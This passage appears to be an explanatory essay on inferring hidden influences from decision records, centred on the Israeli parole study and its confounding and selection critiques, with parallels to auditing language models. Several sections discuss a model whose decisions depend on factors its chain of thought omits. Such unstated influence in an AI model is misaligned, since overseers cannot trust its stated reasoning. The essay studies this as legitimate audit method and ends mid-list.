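# Inferring hidden influences on a decision-maker from outcome data

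## What it takes to infer a hidden influence from decisions

Judges give reasons for their decisions, and increasingly AI systems do too. A parole judge writes a ruling that cites the prisoner's record. A language model, an AI system that produces text, rejects a loan application and writes that the applicant's debts are too high. An outsider who collects many such decisions may notice a pattern that the reasons don't mention, such as the judge refusing parole more often towards the end of a session, or the model approving members of one religion more often than members of another. A factor is any feature of a case or its circumstances that might influence the decision, and a hidden influence is a factor that changes decisions but does not appear among the reasons given for them. Whether a record of decisions can prove that a hidden influence exists is a problem in causal inference, the part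 of statistics that deals with the effects of one thing on another.

Stated reasoning is the reasons a decision-maker gives, whether in a judge's written opinion or in the text a model produces before or with its answer. Language models often produce a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. For a loan application, a model might use this text to work out the ratio of debt to income, weigh that against the credit history and conclude that the loan should be rejected. In a behavioural audit, someone tests a system using only its inputs and outputs, for example by sending a model a thousand loan applications and counting the approvals. People who study courts nearly always have to work this way, because they cannot observe a judge's thinking directly.

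The court studies grew out of American legal realism, a twentieth-century movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy*, the realists held that in most litigated cases legal reasons are not enough to determine the decision, so other causes must help explain it. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pessoa, tested a caricature of this view, that justice is "what the judge ate for breakfast", by comparing Israeli parole rulings before and after the judges' meal breaks.

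### The same case with and without the factor

Y is the decision in a single case, 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal. Y(1) is the decision the judge would reach with the factor present, and Y(0) is the decision the same judge would reach on the same case without it. Statisticians call these two values potential outcomes. The factor influences the decision in this case if they differ. Holland (1986) stressed in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. Whether a late hearing hurt a prisoner, for example, depends on which other hearing time it is compared with.

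Each hearing happens only once, so if it took place late, the record contains Y(1) and nobody can observe Y(0). Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The statistical solution is to estimate the average effect across cases instead of the effect in a single case. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) over all cases minus the mean of Y(0) over all cases. Late hearings can be used to estimate the first mean, and early hearings the second.

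But late hearings reveal the mean of Y(1) only among the cases that came up late, and those may be unlike the rest. For the simple situation in which the factor has the same effect on every case, Holland's algebra gives:

observed difference = average effect + [mean of Y(0) in cases with the factor − mean of Y(0) in cases without it]

The bracketed term measures how much the two groups would have differed without the factor's influence. It is zero when the factor is unrelated to the other causes of the decision, and subtracting one group's average outcome from the other's then gives the factor's average effect. Otherwise, the result combines the effect with that existing difference, and the two can't be separated using the outcomes alone.

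Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, show how a treatment with no average effect can look harmful. They use twenty imaginary patients whose outcomes are known both with and without a heart transplant. Seven of the thirteen who received a transplant died (54 per cent), compared with three of the seven who did not (43 per cent). Yet ten of the twenty would have died if all had received transplants, and ten if none had. Transplants look harmful because critically ill patients were more likely both to receive one (75 per cent against 50 for the others) and to die. The death rate was two thirds among the critically ill and a quarter among the others, with or without a transplant. The same pattern could appear in a court where prisoners with weak cases tended to be heard late. Late prisoners would be refused more often, even though the hour had no effect on average.

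### Confounders, selection and random assignment

Critical illness is a confounder in that example, meaning it affects both the factor and the outcome and so makes them vary together without one causing the other. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a doctor who prefers one of two treatments for the patients he considers sicker. That treatment will have worse results even if the two are equally good. Similarly, a court clerk who schedules repeat offenders last would make late hearings look harsh.

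Selection occurs when the outcome affects which cases are counted. Suppose a judge hears 100 requests in the morning and 100 in the afternoon and grants half of each, but the archive omits 25 of the afternoon refusals. A researcher using the archive finds a grant rate of 50 per cent in the morning and 67 per cent in the afternoon. In *Epidemiology*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins distinguish confounding from selection bias by their structure. Confounding arises from a common cause of the factor and the outcome. Selection bias arises when the researcher looks only at cases that share a common effect of the factor and the outcome (or of their causes), such as presence in the archive.

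Random assignment means setting the factor by chance, so that it is unrelated to every other cause of the decision. Hernán and Robins imagine an experimenter on a pavement in Madrid who flips a coin whenever a pedestrian approaches and looks up at the sky if it lands heads. If 55 per cent of pedestrians look up when the experimenter does and 1 per cent do when the experimenter looks straight ahead, the coin flip rules out the explanation that the two groups were different sorts of people. Assigning court hearing times by lottery would rule out the same kind of explanation, but it would not correct for refusals later lost from the archive.

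### The five conditions

An argument from decisions to a hidden influence needs five premises:

1. The association is real: decisions in cases with the factor differ from decisions in cases without it by more than chance would produce.
2. The assignment of the factor is independent of the other causes of the decision.
3. No selection on outcomes determines which cases enter the comparison.
4. The contrast changes only that factor.
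5. The stated reasoning omits the factor as a reason.

Therefore the factor is a hidden influence on the decisions.

Each premise rules out a different mistake. Without a real association, the observer mistakes noise for a cause, and the risk grows with the number of factors tested. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, testing a hundred irrelevant factors will produce about five false "influences". *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated behavioural audit that generates and tests many candidate factors, so it divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of candidates.

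If the assignment is not independent, the observer attributes a confounder's effect to the factor. This can exaggerate an effect, invent one, hide one or reverse it. In an example from Hernán and Robins, aspirin halves the risk of death over five years, but doctors tend to give it to people at high risk of cardiovascular death, so those who take it die one and a half times as often as those who don't. Selection can instead produce an association in the recorded cases that may not exist in the court's decisions as a whole.

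When a contrast changes more than one thing, one of the changes may well have influenced the decisions, but the observer can attribute the effect to the wrong one. A meal break brings food, rest and perhaps a better mood, and comparing rulings before and after it cannot show which of these mattered. Hernán and Robins discuss a related problem, multiple versions of a treatment: "a heart transplant" has no single effect if a patient would survive with one surgeon and die with another. Gender in a job application also comes in multiple versions. The edits that Arcuschin and colleagues tested signal it variously by pronoun, first name or an explicit word, and a first name may also hint at age or class. Their audit uses another language model to discard factors whose edits introduce other differences.

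An influence is hidden only if the decision-maker omits it from the stated reasoning. This premise, omission, fails if the decision-maker cites the factor there as a reason, which is called verbalisation. The influence is then real but disclosed. Merely repeating an applicant's religion among the facts of the file in a chain of thought does not count as verbalisation.

### Average influence, the single decision and concealment

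People who suspect a hidden influence tend to confuse three claims: that the factor influences decisions on average, that it changed a particular decision, and that the decision-maker concealed it. Outcome data provide the most direct evidence about the first claim.

Courts treat the average effect and the single case as separate questions. Dawid and Musio recount a suit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had caused diabetes in individual plaintiffs. Pfizer won. The court was willing to consider the general claim only for the highest dose, 80 milligrams, and found the individual claim unproved in both test cases. Lawyers often apply a "but for" test to the individual claim, asking whether this woman would have developed diabetes but for the drug. For a prisoner,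 the question would be whether the board would have granted parole but for the late hearing.

Even an excellent experiment can leave partly open whether a treatment caused a particular person's outcome. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, suppose a very large randomised trial in which 30 per cent of people with a headache recover after aspirin and 12 per cent recover without it. Ann, who is like the people in the trial, took aspirin and recovered. Of every 100 people like her, 30 recover with aspirin. At most 12 of those 30 would have recovered anyway, because only 12 in 100 recover without the drug, so aspirin cured at least 18. It may have cured all 30, if the 12 who recover without aspirin would still have had a headache after taking it. The probability that aspirin cured Ann is therefore between 0.6 (18/30) and 1. A larger trial of the same kind would not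 narrow this range.

Aspirin has a big effect in this trial. Suppose instead that prisoners' requests are randomly assigned to early or late hearings, and a judge grants 54 per cent of those heard early and 50 per cent of those heard late. By the same arithmetic, the probability that a given request granted in an early hearing would have been refused in a late one is between 7 and 93 per cent, so we know almost nothing about whether the early hearing helped that prisoner.

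A factor can change individual decisions even when its average effect is zero. In Zeus's family, the transplant killed six of the twenty patients and saved six others, so its average effect was zero. Comparing overall approval rates will likewise not reveal a factor that helps some applicants and harms an equal number of others.

To say that someone concealed an influence is to claim that they knew of it and meant to hide it. When Danziger and colleagues surveyed members of parole boards, the respondents were unaware that the order of cases had any effect on rulings. In the view of Arcuschin and colleagues, an influence missing from a model's chain of thought undermines oversight through its stated reasoning, whether or not the omission is deliberate. A table of decisions and reasons can show that an influence was omitted, but showing that the omission was deliberate requires other evidence,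 such as a private note in which the judge admits the real reason.

### What rerunning a case changes

The chief difference between studying a judge and studying a language model is that a researcher can repeat the model's decision under the same conditions. The model can receive the same loan application a thousand times, with and without the suspected factor. Last year's parole hearing cannot be repeated this way, because the prisoner has served more time and the judge may remember the file.

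Repeating a test reveals both potential outcomes only under certain assumptions, of which Holland lists two. The response must not depend on when the test takes place (temporal stability), and the earlier test must not affect the later one (causal transience). A light switch normally satisfies both, so anyone can learn what it does by flicking it, unless the light has been going on and off for no apparent reason. A judge who remembers the first hearing violates causal transience. A language model comes much closer than the judge to satisfying both assumptions, provided that the auditor starts each run with no memory of earlier runs and the model's developer has not altered it in between.

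Language models commonly choose their words partly at random, so the same application can be approved on one run and rejected on the next. Hernán and Robins allow for such outcomes by replacing the fixed values Y(1) and Y(0) with probabilities. For example, Zeus might have a 90 per cent chance of dying with a transplant and a 10 per cent chance without. Running one loan application many times can estimate both probabilities for that application, which no archive of hearings can do for a prisoner. If the model approves the application in 90 per cent of runs with the factor and 10 per cent without, the reasoning that Dawid and colleagues applied to Ann gives at least an 89 per cent probability that the factor made the difference to a given approval.

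A single run of each version is much weaker evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues collected one response per version, so any one reversal in their data could be due to chance. Their evidence for an average influence is that more reversals went in one direction than the other over many hundreds of applications.

Control over the input also changes which of the five conditions are hard to meet. An auditor who inserts the factor decides which applications have it, and one who keeps every run avoids selection. This largely removes the two most serious problems in studying courts. However, the edit may still change more than the factor, and rerunning the model cannot settle whether a given sentence in a chain of thought cites the factor as a reason or only repeats it.

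## Confounding: the Israeli parole study and the order of cases

The Israeli parole study is the best-known attempt to find a hidden influence in court records. Danziger and colleagues collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges sat on two parole boards, which serve four prisons and handle about 40 per cent of the country's parole requests. A criminologist and a social worker advise the judge on each board. About 78 per cent of the rulings were on requests for parole. In the rest, a prisoner or parolee wanted a change of terms, such as the removal of a tracking device.

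A judge decided between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Two meals split the day into three sessions: a late-morning snack, after about eight cases on average, and lunch, after about eleven more. At the start of a session, judges ruled for the prisoner about 65 per cent of the time. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 per cent after the meal. All eight judges granted a larger share of requests at the start of sessions than at the end.

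The near-zero figure comes from the end of the longer sessions. The published graph covers the first 95 per cent of cases in each session. If it covered only the first 80 per cent, the drop would be about 45 percentage points instead of 65, which the researchers suggest may be why nobody on the boards had noticed it.

How to interpret the study also depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. The researchers counted 64.2 per cent of requests as rejected, but 48.4 per cent of those rejections were deferrals, in which the board postponed the case, usually by about a month. That makes roughly 400 grants, 345 deferrals and 370 final refusals. The researchers grouped deferrals with refusals because both leave the prisoner in prison. But a board that postpones a case because a report is missing has not turned the prisoner down, and the graph can't show whether prisoners heard later in a session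 received more refusals or more deferrals. Using newer records from the same setting, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* that both became more common later in a session.

### The regression

A falling grant rate might simply mean that weaker cases come up later. To allow for this, Danziger and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. If p is the probability of a favourable ruling, then p/(1 − p) is the odds, and the model has roughly this form:

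log[p/(1 − p)] = the judge's usual level + a × (decisions so far that day) + b × (early place in the session) + c × (features of the case)

Each coefficient is the change in the log odds when everything else in the equation stays the same. The case features were the severity of the crime, months served, previous imprisonments, whether a rehabilitation programme was available, the prisoner's sex, and whether the prisoner was Jewish or Arab. Some versions added the share of favourable rulings so far that day, in case judges were working to a quota.

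The odds of a favourable ruling fell by about 7.5 per cent with each further decision in the day. Apart from this decline, the first case after lunch had about 18 times the odds of cases beyond the third place in the same session. If those later cases had a 10 per cent chance, the first would have a 66 per cent chance. The advantage of going early was inconsistent, though. Of the model's nine terms for the first three places in the three sessions, six were significant at the 5 per cent level. The third case after lunch did no better than the ones that followed it.

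A rehabilitation programme multiplied the odds that a request was granted by about 12, and each previous imprisonment cut them by about a fifth. The severity of the crime and the time served made no reliable difference. The data showed no sign of a quota, since judges who had granted more requests earlier in the day were more likely to grant the next one.

A regression can control only for the variables included in it. This one did not include whether the prisoner had a lawyer or which prison he came from.

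### Why the order looked arbitrary

For the pattern to show a hidden influence, a case's place in the queue had to be independent of all other factors that affected the ruling. Danziger and colleagues argued that nobody was in a position to make it depend on those factors. The judge chose when to take a break but learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared, so the judge couldn't go to lunch early to put off a promising case. The severity of the case just decided did not predict whether a break would follow.

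With rare exceptions, the researchers wrote, cases were heard in the order in which the prisoners' attorneys arrived. The attorneys waited in a room from which they could not see the hearings and left through a different door, so they had no way of learning that favourable rulings were more common just after a meal. When the researchers asked 23 defence attorneys what influences parole rulings, none mentioned the order of cases. The board members were also unaware of any effect.

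The measured features of the cases also gave little evidence of confounding. The researchers calculated 20 correlations between a case's position and features such as severity and previous imprisonments. Four were statistically significant, but all four were small and formed no consistent pattern. On average, prisoners in the first three and last three places of a session had almost the same number of previous imprisonments (1.91 and 1.95) and had served similar terms (31 and 28 months). The first three had committed slightly more serious crimes, which should have made the early rulings harsher, if anything.

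Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decision-making at Cornell Law School, suspected that the judges had ordered their cases without the researchers realising it, according to Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011). Levav replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed that the order was arbitrary.

### Prisoners without lawyers

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed three attorneys, a parole judge and five officials from the prison service and court administration, and collected 227 further decisions. Their letter, *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* (2011), appeared in the same journal as the original study.

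From the interviews, they concluded that the order was not random. The board tries to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and start on another prison afterwards. Within each session, prisoners without a lawyer usually go last. These prisoners made up about a third of all cases and won 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for prisoners with a lawyer.

Legal representation is therefore a confounder, because prisoners with lawyers tend to be heard earlier and are more likely to get parole. Late cases would do worse whether lawyers improve prisoners' chances or the prisoners who get lawyers had better prospects anyway.

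The original defence of the order mostly addressed the possibility that someone was arranging the queue to take advantage of the judge's mood. But confounding can occur without any such intent. A clerk who lets the lawyers go first so that they can get back to the office will produce it without knowing anything about grant rates, even if the judge doesn't know which case is next. The rule that attorneys' arrival times set the order also doesn't cover prisoners without an attorney.

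Suppose nine prisoners from one prison come before a judge whose rulings are unaffected by the order of cases. The six with lawyers go first, and the three without go last. The judge grants 35 per cent of requests from prisoners with lawyers and 15 per cent from those without, so the grant rate drops after the sixth case. The board then eats and moves on to another prison, where prisoners with lawyers again go first, and the rate returns to 35 per cent. To someone who had only the order of cases and the rulings, judges would seem to become harsher before each meal and more lenient after it, although neither the meal nor the order affected the rulings.

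Real sessions vary in length and the practice has exceptions, so the change would be more gradual than this. If u is the share of prisoners at a given position who have no lawyer, the grant rate at that position is

35 − 20u per cent.

Since u lies between 0 and 1, the rate must stay between 15 and 35 per cent. The reported rate started at about 65 per cent and ended near zero. Hearing unrepresented prisoners last can therefore explain the direction of the fall and the recovery after meals, but no more than 20 points of the drop, whether the drop is taken as 65 points or the more typical 45. Representation could produce the whole curve only if prisoners with lawyers won 65 per cent of the time and those without almost never did, which is far from what Weinshall-Margel and Shapard found.

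Other features of the queue may have added to the decline. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard guessed that lawyers with several clients present their best cases first. Glöckner (2016) showed by simulation that a decline would also appear if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break.

### The authors' reply and a second set of records

Danziger et al. replied that their results stood. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) discusses their reply in detail. They had added legal representation to the regression, and case order and the meal break remained "robust predictors" in every analysis. Having a lawyer was always associated with a higher chance of release, but the association was not significant in every model. They also said that the prison of origin did not determine the order, although they had that information for only five of the 50 days, and that too few lawyers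 had several clients for this to matter.

The reply is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that representation explains the whole effect. But as Chatziathanasiou points out, it doesn't report how much the effect shrank, which is the figure a reader most needs. An association can lose half its size and still be highly significant in a sample of more than a thousand rulings, so we can't tell from the reply whether the remaining fall was 60 points or 25.

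The original effect was so large that some psychologists thought it impossible. Daniel Lakens, whose criticism Chatziathanasiou recounts, compared it to the difference in height between young men and women in the Netherlands. He argued that if hunger affected people this much, nobody would need a study to notice, because society would have organised itself around it. This is a stronger reason to doubt that hunger was the cause than to doubt that the grant rate fell. An implausibly large effect is often a sign that something else is contributing.

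Newer records give a better idea of the size of the decline. Meier and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, analysed 804 rulings on new parole requests from 2005, 2006 and 2008, leaving out postponed cases. The grant rate fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent over a session, roughly half the drop in the original study. Each further place in the queue lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, holding constant the judge, the session, the day of the week, the features of the case and the presence of a lawyer. The pattern also held separately for prisoners with and without lawyers.

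Their data also confirm that representation varied with position. Prisoners in the first three places were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those who came later, and having a lawyer went with an 18-point higher chance of parole among otherwise similar prisoners. The contribution of a confounder to the difference between two groups is approximately

(how much more common it is in one group) × (how much it changes the decision).

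Here that is 0.17 × 18, or about 3 points. The same formula gives the 20-point maximum from Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's figures if every early prisoner is represented and no late prisoner is. In the newer records, prisoners were sorted much less completely by representation, so representation explains only a small part of the pattern.

Confounders that nobody recorded are still a serious possibility, given another of the paper's results. Meier and colleagues mainly studied whether early release affects reoffending, and they used the order of hearings as a kind of lottery for parole. Prisoners who came up later were more likely to return to prison, by about one percentage point per place. The researchers attribute this to the later prisoners spending longer inside, which they think made them more likely to reoffend. Taken literally, their main estimate means that parole lowers the chance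 of return by 64 percentage points for prisoners whose release depended on their place in the queue. That is a large effect when only 42 per cent of the whole sample returned at all, although the standard error is 26 points, so the true figure could be much smaller.

The same two results would appear if prisoners at higher risk of reoffending tended to be heard later. Judges would refuse those prisoners more often, and those prisoners would reoffend more often, even if neither the order of cases nor the extra months in prison had any effect. The researchers think differences between early and late prisoners are unlikely to explain their findings. They checked for such differences more thoroughly than the original study did, but mostly for features recorded in the data.

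### What balance checks can miss

Meier and colleagues tested whether 12 features varied with a prisoner's place in the queue. Only one did: whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Officials had told them that the Israeli Prison Service set the order randomly, but it was not random with respect to legal representation. The 17-point gap in representation is more than four times its standard error of 4 points, and a random order would almost never produce a gap that large.

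If the researchers had not recorded who had a lawyer, as in the original analysis, the other 11 features would all have passed the balance check and the order would have looked as good as random. Balance on measured features is evidence of balance on unmeasured ones only if the process that sorted the cases would have made a measured feature unbalanced. If a clerk sorts cases by whether a lawyer is present, the severity of the crimes will still look balanced unless prisoners with lawyers have committed different crimes from the rest. Random assignment is much more convincing than a table of similar averages because it tends to balance even the features that no one has thought of.

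Some balance checks are also too weak to detect a biased case order. In the original study, 98.3 per cent of prisoners had a rehabilitation programme available, so this share could hardly have differed much between early and late cases, even if the order was heavily biased.

Israeli law requires the judge to consider several things that the newer data lack, including any pending indictments. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that prisoners with fewer indictments might come up earlier. To estimate how much such gaps could matter, they used a method by the economist Emily Oster, based on how far an estimate moves when researchers add the measured features to the regression. They calculated that sorting on unmeasured features would have to be more than three times as strong as sorting on measured ones to reduce the effect of order to zero. This is reassuring if the two kinds of feature are correlated,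 as they may be when prisoners with long sentences also have more charges pending, but less so if the order depends on something unrelated to the measured features. If the measured features are almost perfectly balanced across the order of cases, sorting three times as strong may still be weak.

Much of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how the order of cases was set. According to the original study, it depended on when the attorneys arrived. According to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, the board heard cases prison by prison, with unrepresented prisoners last. According to the officials in the newer paper, the prison service set the order randomly, although late vans and traffic sometimes changed it. These accounts can't all be complete descriptions of the same practice, but the practice may have changed between the periods or differed between boards.

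Nine interviews revealed which variable was missing from the original analysis. No regression on the existing variables could have identified it. Once researchers knew about the missing variable, they could use a regression to estimate how much of the fall it explained.

### Confounding in the logs of AI systems

It is easy to make the same mistake with logs of an AI system's decisions. Suppose that, at any hour of the day, a bank's language model approves 70 per cent of the loan applications that branch staff submit and 40 per cent of those that customers submit through the website. The website accounts for a fifth of applications at nine in the morning and four fifths by eight in the evening. The overall approval rate falls from 64 per cent to 46 per cent over the day solely because the case mix changes, meaning the composition of the cases that the model decides at a given time. Someone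 who plots the approval rate by the hour might wrongly conclude that the model becomes stricter in the evening.

If the log records where each application came from, comparing website applications only with other website applications removes the problem. The causes are often harder to separate. A broker who specialises in risky loans might send a batch every Friday afternoon, when hardly anyone else applies. The time, the user and the type of case then vary together, and the log contains almost no ordinary Friday afternoon applications to compare with the broker's. Adding all three to a regression would not help much, because its estimates would depend on assumptions about how the model treats cases that it has rarely or never received.

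Some relevant facts may be missing from the log. The bank may send applications to a cheaper model at busy times, or its engineers may have changed the instructions sent with each application halfway through the month. An analyst who didn't know this would be comparing two decision-makers while believing there was only one. Danziger and colleagues could at least see which judge had made each ruling, and allowed for differences between judges.

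The same problem arises when the suspected influence is religion. If members of one religion live mainly in a lower-income region, or tend to apply for a different kind of loan, a gap in approval rates doesn't show that the model responded to their religion. Matching applicants on income and loan type helps, but the analyst, like the parole researchers, can account only for recorded variables, and unrecorded differences could still explain the gap.

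An analyst should therefore start by asking the people who run the system who submits the applications, what determines their order, which model handles them and what has changed over the period. If the answers show that the analyst can't determine the cause of the Friday effect from the log, the analyst can rerun some of the Friday applications on a Tuesday with the same model and instructions. If their approval rate stays the same, the Friday effect came from the applications.

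### The study as an argument for AI in courts

The parole study has long been cited in debates about whether courts should use AI. Critics of risk-assessment software such as COMPAS, which gives judges an estimate of the risk a defendant poses, worry that it will be biased against some groups. A common answer is that human judges are biased too, and Chatziathanasiou found the study cited in support of this answer in scholarly articles, policy papers and opinion pieces. In 2017, for example, the economist Jennifer Doleac mentioned judges' hunger and the results of their local football teams when arguing for the use of algorithms in American criminal justice.

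Chatziathanasiou, a legal scholar at the University of Münster, objects that this makes the comparison with machines unfair. Automated tools also carry risks, and legislators have to weigh these against the faults of the existing system. If they believe that hunger makes judges refuse parole, almost any tool will look like an improvement. He calls this selective use of evidence "problem gerrymandering", because people draw the boundaries of the problem to suit a solution they already favour. He also worries about public trust in the courts, and notes that far-right populists in Germany have used the study to demand less money for judges.

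He goes too far when he concludes from the evidence he discusses that there is no hungry judge effect. The order of cases could still have an influence even if a confounder produces part of the pattern, and in the records they published three years later, Meier and colleagues still found a decline after allowing for lawyers. But his objection to the use of the study doesn't depend on that conclusion, because the evidence was too uncertain to support a major change in how courts work, even if order does have some effect.

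The right remedy also depends on the cause. If judges become harsher as a session goes on, more frequent breaks might be enough, and Meier and colleagues suggest making them mandatory. If prisoners heard late in a session do worse because they have no lawyer, they need lawyers. An algorithm using the same thin files might refuse prisoners without lawyers just as often, at any time of day.

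## Selection: when outcomes determine which cases are counted

Even randomly ordering the parole hearings would not have ruled out selection. Danziger and colleagues found that favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before a meal will therefore make fewer favourable rulings late in a session, even if hunger has no effect on the judge.

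In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) used a computer simulation to estimate how large this effect could be. He could not test the idea on the real rulings because the people who gave Danziger and colleagues the data did not allow them to share it.

### An unbiased judge with an hour to fill

The simulation works as follows:

1. The program creates 10,000 cases in random order. Each has a 36 per cent chance of being favourable, which is the grant rate in the parole study.
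2. It gives each case a length, using the real averages of 7.37 and 5.21 minutes plus some random variation. In the simplest version, the lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 minutes.
3. An imaginary judge hears the cases in order, in sessions of up to 60 minutes. If the next case fits into the time left, she hears it. If it doesn't, she takes a break, and that case becomes the first of the next session.
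4. The program calculates the share of favourable rulings at each position in a session.

The program sets each ruling before the case has a position, so position can't affect the ruling. Even so, the grant rate falls from about 45 per cent at the first position to almost zero at the last positions, around the fourteenth case.

To see why, suppose that five minutes remain. Of every 1,000 cases that might come next, 360 are favourable and 640 are unfavourable. Only 12 per cent of the favourable cases take less than five minutes, which makes about 43, compared with 46 per cent of the unfavourable ones, about 294. If the judge hears another case before the break, the chance that it is favourable is therefore 43 in 337, or about 13 per cent. Glöckner's distributions give these figures for other amounts of time:

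| Minutes left | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of the cases heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 7 | 43% | 81% | 23% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

Less time usually remains for cases later in the session, so favourable cases are more likely than unfavourable ones to be missing from the late positions, and the grant rate falls with position. Glöckner calls this selective dropout.

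The missing cases reappear after the break. With five minutes left, 88 per cent of favourable cases and 54 per cent of unfavourable ones don't fit. That is 317 and 346 of the 1,000 possible next cases, so a postponed case has a 48 per cent chance of being favourable. Averaged over all the amounts of time that might remain, the chance that a case runs over the limit is roughly proportional to its length. The favourable share of postponed cases is then about

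(0.36 × 7.37) / (0.36 × 7.37 + 0.64 × 5.21) = 44 per cent,

which is close to the 45 per cent at which the simulated sessions start. To someone looking at the graph, the break would seem to have made the judge more generous.

In the real data, the second and third cases of a session also tended to have better outcomes than later ones. Glöckner suggests that judges may sometimes have postponed several cases together, such as those from one prison.

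### What happens without foresight

The imaginary judge knows exactly how long the next case will take, but the real judges reportedly had no details of it in advance. Glöckner argues that a rough guess is enough, and that a judge could make one from the thickness of the file, the type of request or the presence of a lawyer, without knowing how she would rule. Chatziathanasiou finds this plausible and adds that a clerk might have left a note on the file. Neither has direct evidence that the judges planned their breaks this way.

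Glöckner therefore also simulated a judge who cannot predict how long a case will take. She keeps starting cases until the hour is up, then finishes the one she is hearing. The artefact disappears, and the grant rate is about 36 per cent at every position.

The judge with foresight produces a bias because whether she hears a case in twelfth place depends on the length of that case itself. Mind Hacks' *rational judges not extraneous factors in decisions* (2016), a blog post about the simulation, points out that not every session had a twelfth case, and that sessions with many unfavourable rulings were more likely to have one, because twelve cases fit into an hour only if most of them are short. But this does not explain the original graph if the cases are independent, since the twelfth case still has a 36 per cent chance of being favourable after eleven quick refusals.

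Glöckner then changed the simulation without foresight by giving each ruling a weak correlation of 0.10 with the one before, since the real rulings were also correlated, and by dropping the last 5 per cent of cases in each session. The grant rate fell by about 15 percentage points over a session. A correlation this weak can lower the rate by only about 4 points, so most of the fall comes from dropping cases. Dropping them lowers the rate because the case during which time runs out is the last of its session, and it is more likely than usual to be long and therefore favourable.

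Glöckner dropped those cases to match the 95 per cent cut-off in the original graph, but Danziger and colleagues describe the cut-off ambiguously. They may have removed the end of each day's sessions, as he assumed. Or they may have ended the graph at the position by which 95 per cent of all the cases had come up. This would hide the latest positions but would not create an artefact, because no case would be removed for its length.

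Later work makes it unlikely that dropping cases explains much of the decline. In *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) obtained the original data from Levav and plotted every position with at least two rulings. The grant rate still fell from about 60 per cent to about zero. Each of the last few points is based on only a handful of cases, but they also ran a regression on all 1,112 rulings. Each additional position in a session cut the odds of a grant by about a third, holding constant the features of the case, the minutes elapsed and the number of requests already granted in that session.

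The regression doesn't rule out selection by a judge with foresight. The judges reportedly decided when to end a session. Daljord and colleagues note this but took the length of each session as given, because modelling that choice would have made the analysis much more complicated.

### Sessions with different grant rates

The explanation in the Mind Hacks post can work without foresight if grant rates differ between whole sessions. Suppose a judge grants 60 per cent of requests on half the days and 20 per cent on the other half, perhaps because the prisons send different kinds of prisoner. At the average hearing times, about nine cases fit into an hour on the generous days and ten or eleven on the strict days. The combined graph shows a grant rate of 40 per cent for the first nine positions and 20 per cent from the tenth, although the judge's grant rate does not change during any session.

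The parole data contain signs of this. In a supplementary analysis, Danziger and colleagues found that judges were more likely to take a break when they had granted a larger share of requests so far that day. After the same number of cases in a session, a judge who had granted 60 per cent had about 1.7 times the odds of taking a break as one who had granted 20 per cent. Sessions therefore tended to end sooner on days when judges granted more requests, so stricter days were over-represented at late positions.

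A researcher can remove this bias by comparing early and late cases within the same session. Danziger and colleagues included each judge's usual grant rate in their regression, which removes the bias from differences between judges but not the bias from differences between a single judge's good and bad days.

### How much of the decline selection could explain

Glöckner estimates that time management could account for a drop in the grant rate of 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on how much the judges could foresee. The real drop was about 65 points. His simulated sessions start at a grant rate of about 45 per cent instead of the actual 65. He acknowledges that the high rate at the very start of the day is especially hard to explain, because a judge is unlikely to have postponed those cases from an earlier day.

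The upper end of his range also depends on how much hearing times vary. The simplest version uses a standard deviation of 2 minutes, but in the real data it was about 5 minutes for both kinds of ruling. The times for the two kinds overlap so much that a short hearing is a much weaker sign of an unfavourable ruling. Glöckner also ran a version with more variable, more realistic times and reports a similar downward slope. With the parameters he gives for that version, however, even the shortest cases have about a 25 per cent chance of being favourable. The expected grant rate therefore can't fall below that at any position, and any lower rates come from small numbers of cases. That limits the fall to about 20 percentage points, so an estimate of 45 looks too high for the real judges.

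The simulation shows that a steep decline could occur without hunger or fatigue if judges managed their time in a certain way, but it doesn't show that they did so. To show that time management caused the decline, researchers would need evidence of it in the court's records.

Hearing times could provide such evidence. If judges postpone long cases, the first case after a break should take longer than the second, even when both are refusals. In the simplest version of the simulation, refusals that open a session last about 6 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for all refusals. Gradual fatigue would not produce such a sudden difference between the first two cases.

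### Scoring only the correct answers

People who evaluate language models can introduce the same kind of bias by choosing which answers to score. Some studies of faithfulness, the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer, score only the questions that the model answered correctly, perhaps because it is hard to tell what a wrong answer reveals about the reasoning. Since correctness is an outcome, this selects cases by outcome, and the resulting score applies only to the model's correct answers.

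Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured the effect of this filter on arithmetic problems in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. They gave each model two versions of every problem in separate runs. The first was the original. In the second, they replaced one step with a different value, for example by stating that the third step gives 12, and a program worked out the new correct answer. Two variables record what happened on each problem:

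- C is 1 if the model solved the original problem and 0 if it didn't.
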